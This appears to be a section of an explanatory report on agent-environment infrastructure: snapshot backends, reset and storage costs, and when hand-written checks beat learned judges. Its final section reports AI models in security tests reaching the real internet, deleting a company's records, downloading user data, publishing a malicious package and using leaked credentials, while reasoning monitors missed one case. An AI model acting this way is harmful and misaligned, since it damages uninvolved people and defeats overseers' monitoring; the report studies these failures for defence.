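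| Process checkpoint (CRIU) | memory of running programs | files |
| Container plus process checkpoint (Podman with CRIU) | files and memory | the terminal session |
| Waypoint, DAPLab's own backend | files, memory and the terminal session | remote services |
| Small virtual machine (Firecracker) | memory and devices of a whole machine | the disk, which needs a matching copy |

DAPLab tested three of these backends on Terminal-Bench with an agent that saves intermediate states and returns to the promising ones. With Docker, the agent did about as well as 20 independent attempts, which took more than two hours and solved under 30% of the tasks. With Podman and CRIU, it did worse because saving was slow and the missing terminal session confused it. With Waypoint, it matched the 20 attempts in under ten minutes and then solved more tasks than they had. The backends differ in both speed and how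 completely they save state, so the test doesn't show how much each difference contributed to the results.

Most of the benchmarks in the earlier sections start every run from the beginning, so they can save the files and restart the programs. *SPROUT* (2026), a method for training coding agents, makes this work in the middle of a run as well by banning background processes, so that everything that lasts from one turn to the next is on disk. As a result, an agent can't leave a server running while it works on something else.

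### Ten thousand resets a day

DAPLab's announcement of StateFork gives no times for the individual backends, but the same group had measured most of them a year earlier. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Systems Foundations for Agentic Exploration*, timed one save plus one restore on a 56-core server, varying how much memory or file data had changed. Their tool checkpoint-lite is an early version of Waypoint, as DAPLab's *Waypoint* (2026) explains. The last column multiplies the time for 1 GB of changed files by 10,000:

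| Backend | Nothing changed | 1 GB of memory | 1 GB of files | 10,000 resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRIU | 0.06 s | 0.76 s | can't save files | – |
| Docker | 0.42 s | can't save memory | 5.1 s | 14 hours |
| Podman | 0.84 s | can't save memory | 7.9 s | 22 hours |
| Podman with CRIU | 1.7 s | 9.9 s | 14.7 s | 41 hours |
| checkpoint-lite | 0.42 s | 1.1 s | 2.5 s | 7 hours |
| Amazon virtual machine | 353 s | not measured | not measured | 981 hours, with nothing changed |

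At an assumed price of $1 per machine-hour, the daily bill is between $7 and $41 for the containers and checkpoint-lite, and $981 for Amazon's virtual machines. Judging the same 10,000 runs would cost $3,300 at the Universal Verifier's estimated 33 cents per run. Delay is a bigger problem than cost, because about 41 of Amazon's machines would be busy with resets at any moment.

These totals are higher than ordinary grading needs, because a benchmark saves its starting state once and then only restores it. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) timed restores separately on software-repair tasks. Two systems built on small virtual machines, E2B and CubeSandbox, took 0.42 and 0.64 seconds to restore both files and memory, or 1.2 and 1.8 hours for 10,000 resets. Amazon's slow figure is therefore weak evidence about the speed of virtual machines in general.

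DeltaBox took 1.86 milliseconds, or 19 seconds for all 10,000. It is fast because it copies only what has changed since the last save, and a typical step changed 12.2% of the memory and about 0.005% of the files. That speed matters most for agents that repeatedly return to earlier states. Saving and restoring took 39–51% of their total time on the other systems and 1–2% on DeltaBox.

The Columbia group's newer version also avoids copying unchanged files. In preliminary tests, Ang and colleagues saved the file system in 66 milliseconds regardless of its size, while saving 2 GB with a container took 11.21 seconds. At those speeds, ten thousand saves would take 11 minutes with the newer version and 31 hours with the container.

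Storage follows the same pattern. The software company Cortex first saved complete virtual machines, and found that one with 16 GiB of memory and a 128 GiB disk could produce a snapshot of about 144 GiB. A benchmark needs only one such snapshot to start from, but a developer who wants to regrade old runs after repairing a check must also keep every final state. At 10,000 runs a day, full snapshots would add about 1.4 million GiB daily. If each run changes 10 MB (another assumed value), storing only the changes would add about 100 GB a day.

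Some databases can also create branches, which are copies that share unchanged data. Ang, Durand and colleagues (2026) found in *BranchBench* that none of the systems they tested was good at both creating branches and reading from them. Neon read at nearly full speed but took up to 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch and up to 1,500 times as long to switch to one. Dolt's reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. DAPLab (2026) reports that in a 1,000-step search, Neon stopped after 33 steps because it had reached its limit of 20 active branches, and Dolt had finished 170 when the two-hour time limit ran out.

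A state check is less demanding than that search because each run needs only one branch of the same starting state and can discard it after grading. Many of the databases are also small. Those in Agent World Model average 129 rows, so copying the whole file is the simplest solution.

### What it costs to build one

For Agent World Model, Wang and colleagues report what they paid to generate environments with GPT-5:

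| Stage | Cost per 100 samples |
|---|---|
| Scenarios | $0.43 |
| Tasks | $0.56 |
| Database design | $3.59 |
| Sample data | $13.75 |
| Tool definitions | $23.74 |
| Application code | $12.81 |
| Checks | $2.21 |
| Total | $57.09 |

That is 57 cents per application. Each application has ten checks, so if a "sample" in that row is a single check, the checks for 100 applications cost $22.10 and the total is about $77. Either way, the checks account for less than a third of the total.

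The price is low partly because Wang and colleagues accepted up to 10% errors in each stage. If the database, the data and the code each reached that limit and the errors were independent, 27% of the applications would contain at least one error. The automatic repairs also mainly address code that crashes, so they can miss a check that runs but tests for the wrong thing.

Making training items by hand takes far more effort. In the CUA-Gym paper, Wang and colleagues estimate that a single item takes hours of expert work, and note that each new application needs its own setup procedure and its own way of reading the state.

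What laboratories pay is mostly confidential. For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain gathered answers in early 2026 from 18 people at AI laboratories and at companies that sell environments:

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| One task with its grader | $200–$2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Typical contract | six or seven figures per quarter |
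| Exclusive use | 4–5 times the ordinary price |

CUA-Gym's 32,112 tasks would cost between $6.4 million and $64 million at $200 to $2,000 each. Barber and Denain also cite a September 2025 report in *The Information* that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. By comparison, they put OpenAI's projected spending on research computing for 2026 at about $19 billion.

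The gap between 57 cents and $20,000 is not all profit for the sellers, because Agent World Model's applications have no screens and little data, and buyers also pay for people to check whether a task can be solved and whether an agent can cheat on it. Several interviewees called quality control the main obstacle to producing more. One laboratory researcher complained that most website copies are buggy and useless because their makers let a model write them without checking them much.

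### Checks need maintenance

The four-line calendar check can stop working in at least three ways without anyone editing it. If a developer renames the "start" column, the check crashes, which is the least harmful of the three because somebody will notice. If a new version of the calendar adds a "last modified" field, every agent fails the check. If someone regenerates the sample data, event 41 may become a dentist appointment, and the check will require the agent to move it.

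A mismatch of this kind had made most tasks in Microsoft's EchoChat ungradable.

OSWorld gives a rough idea of the labour. Writing its 369 checks took about 738 hours, at two hours each. About ten people repaired it in 2025. If they worked full time for two months, at 160 hours a month, the repairs took 3,200 hours, or 8.7 hours per task, more than four times as long as writing the checks. Some of that time went into fixing tasks and infrastructure rather than checks, and the total would be lower if people worked part time, but a budget that covers only writing the checks is probably much too small.

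A learned judge doesn't depend on column names, so most of these changes don't affect it. But its verdicts can shift when a developer replaces the underlying model.

### When a check becomes cheaper than a judge

Let F be the cost of writing a task's check and keeping it working, s the cost of running it once, and j the price of one verdict from a judge. After N runs of the task, the check has cost F + sN and the judge jN. The check is cheaper once

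N > F / (j − s)

F is per task, so N counts only the runs of that task. The table below assumes that a check costs 0.1 cents to run and takes two hours to write, that a programmer costs $100 an hour, and that a replica supports 200 tasks. The expensive judge costs 33 cents per run, which is the estimate for the Universal Verifier. The cheap judge makes a single call, which costs half a cent.

| What F includes | F | Break-even against 33 cents | Break-even against half a cent |
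|---|---|---|---|
| Check generated by Agent World Model | $0.02 | 1 run | 6 runs |
| Check written by hand | $200 | 610 runs | 50,000 runs |
| The same, with repairs at OSWorld's rate | $1,070 | 3,300 runs | 270,000 runs |
| Check written by hand, plus a share of a $20,000 replica | $300 | 910 runs | 75,000 runs |
| Check written by hand, plus a share of a $300,000 replica | $1,700 | 5,200 runs | 425,000 runs |

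The last two rows apply when the judge could have worked on the live website and the developer builds the replica only for the check. If the agent needs a replica anyway, because developers don't want it practising on real accounts, both graders share that cost and it doesn't affect the comparison. The formula also ignores the cost of developing the judge, which its owner can spread over every task it grades.

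A benchmark that tests each model 20 times would need 31 models to reach 610 runs per task. Training reaches that number faster. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, a company that builds environments, that developers spend about $2,400 on computing for each training task. At an assumed total cost of $1 per attempt, that pays for 2,400 attempts, which is enough to justify a hand-written check and a share of the cheaper replica, but not the expensive replica. None of the hand-written checks saves enough money to recover its cost when the alternative is the half-cent judge.

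Price isn't the only difference, because wrong verdicts cost money too. Let d be the judge's error rate minus the check's, and L the loss from one wrong verdict. The condition becomes

N > F / (j − s + dL)

On OpenComputer's 120 test runs, the judge made 18 more errors than the checks, so d is 0.15. If a wrong verdict wastes a $1 training attempt, a $200 check breaks even with the half-cent judge after about 1,300 runs instead of 50,000. OpenComputer's judge wasn't a half-cent model, so d for such a judge could be larger or smaller. When verdicts are this cheap, the break-even point depends almost entirely on accuracy. If the judge is more accurate than the check, as SeekJudge may have been in the training comparison on OSWorld, d is negative and the check may never pay off.

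The first row supports generated checks, but it also shows how the formula can mislead. A two-cent check pays for itself almost immediately if it is correct. Testing it on correct and incorrect end states costs more than generating it, and that cost should be included in F.

### What no snapshot can restore

All these costs are for environments that a snapshot captures completely. If an agent sends an email from a real account, restoring the sender's machine removes the message from the "sent" folder but not from the recipient's inbox. Restoring the machine doesn't reverse a payment either. The agent's owner may get a refund, but the bank then has two transactions on record instead of none, and a shop may already have shipped the goods.

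Xu and colleagues considered defining an opposite for each action, to run when an agent needs to go back. They rejected this as a general method because too many actions have no opposite. Restoring a saved state can break even a harmless connection, because the local program resumes an old session with a remote server whose state has since changed, and its login may no longer be valid.

Some researchers are trying to extend snapshots to remote services. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that saves the affected remote state together with the local files and processes, even when the service has no save function. Rolling back undoes the agent's changes both locally and remotely. This could work for a record in an online database, but not for a message that someone has read. Ang, Huang and colleagues conclude that outside services must either keep versions of their own state or be replaced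 by an imitation.

A replica also solves the grading problem. Its mail server can write every outgoing message to a table without delivering any, so the check can read exactly what the agent sent and to whom, and a reset deletes it all. This works only if the replica is closed off from outside systems.

### Tests that reached the real internet

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a secret. Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

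In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target because they had the same name, and it downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package to PyPI, the public collection from which most people install Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The model then used a security company's leaked credentials to get into that company's database.

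To grade such an exercise, a program only has to compare the secret the model submits with the stored one. The result is the same whether the model spent the run on the practice machine or inside somebody else's network. Comparing the practice machine's full state before and after the run would do little better, since the deleted records and the published package were elsewhere. For the same reason, resetting the machine would not have recovered the records or withdrawn the package.

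Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the exercises, knew about the open connection at the time, and the two affected companies that Anthropic had reached by July hadn't detected the intrusions. Anthropic found three of the incidents in July by searching the records of 141,006 runs, after OpenAI disclosed a similar case of its own. The fourth had happened in January and was discovered in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other cases as serious.

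Reading trajectories therefore revealed what checking the practice machine couldn't, but it has the weakness described in the previous section. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and they treated this as true. Anthropic had made a similar mistake in July, when it attributed the attacks largely to the models' belief that the targets were part of the exercise. By September it had concluded that the models had disregarded strong evidence to the contrary and acted recklessly.

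A record of network traffic doesn't depend on what the model writes. If a machine outside the agent's control logs every outgoing connection, the log becomes part of the state, and a check can fail any run that contacts an address outside the exercise. Blocking those connections is better, and the log then shows whether the block works. Anthropic says that testing every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs in real time would have helped expose the problem sooner.
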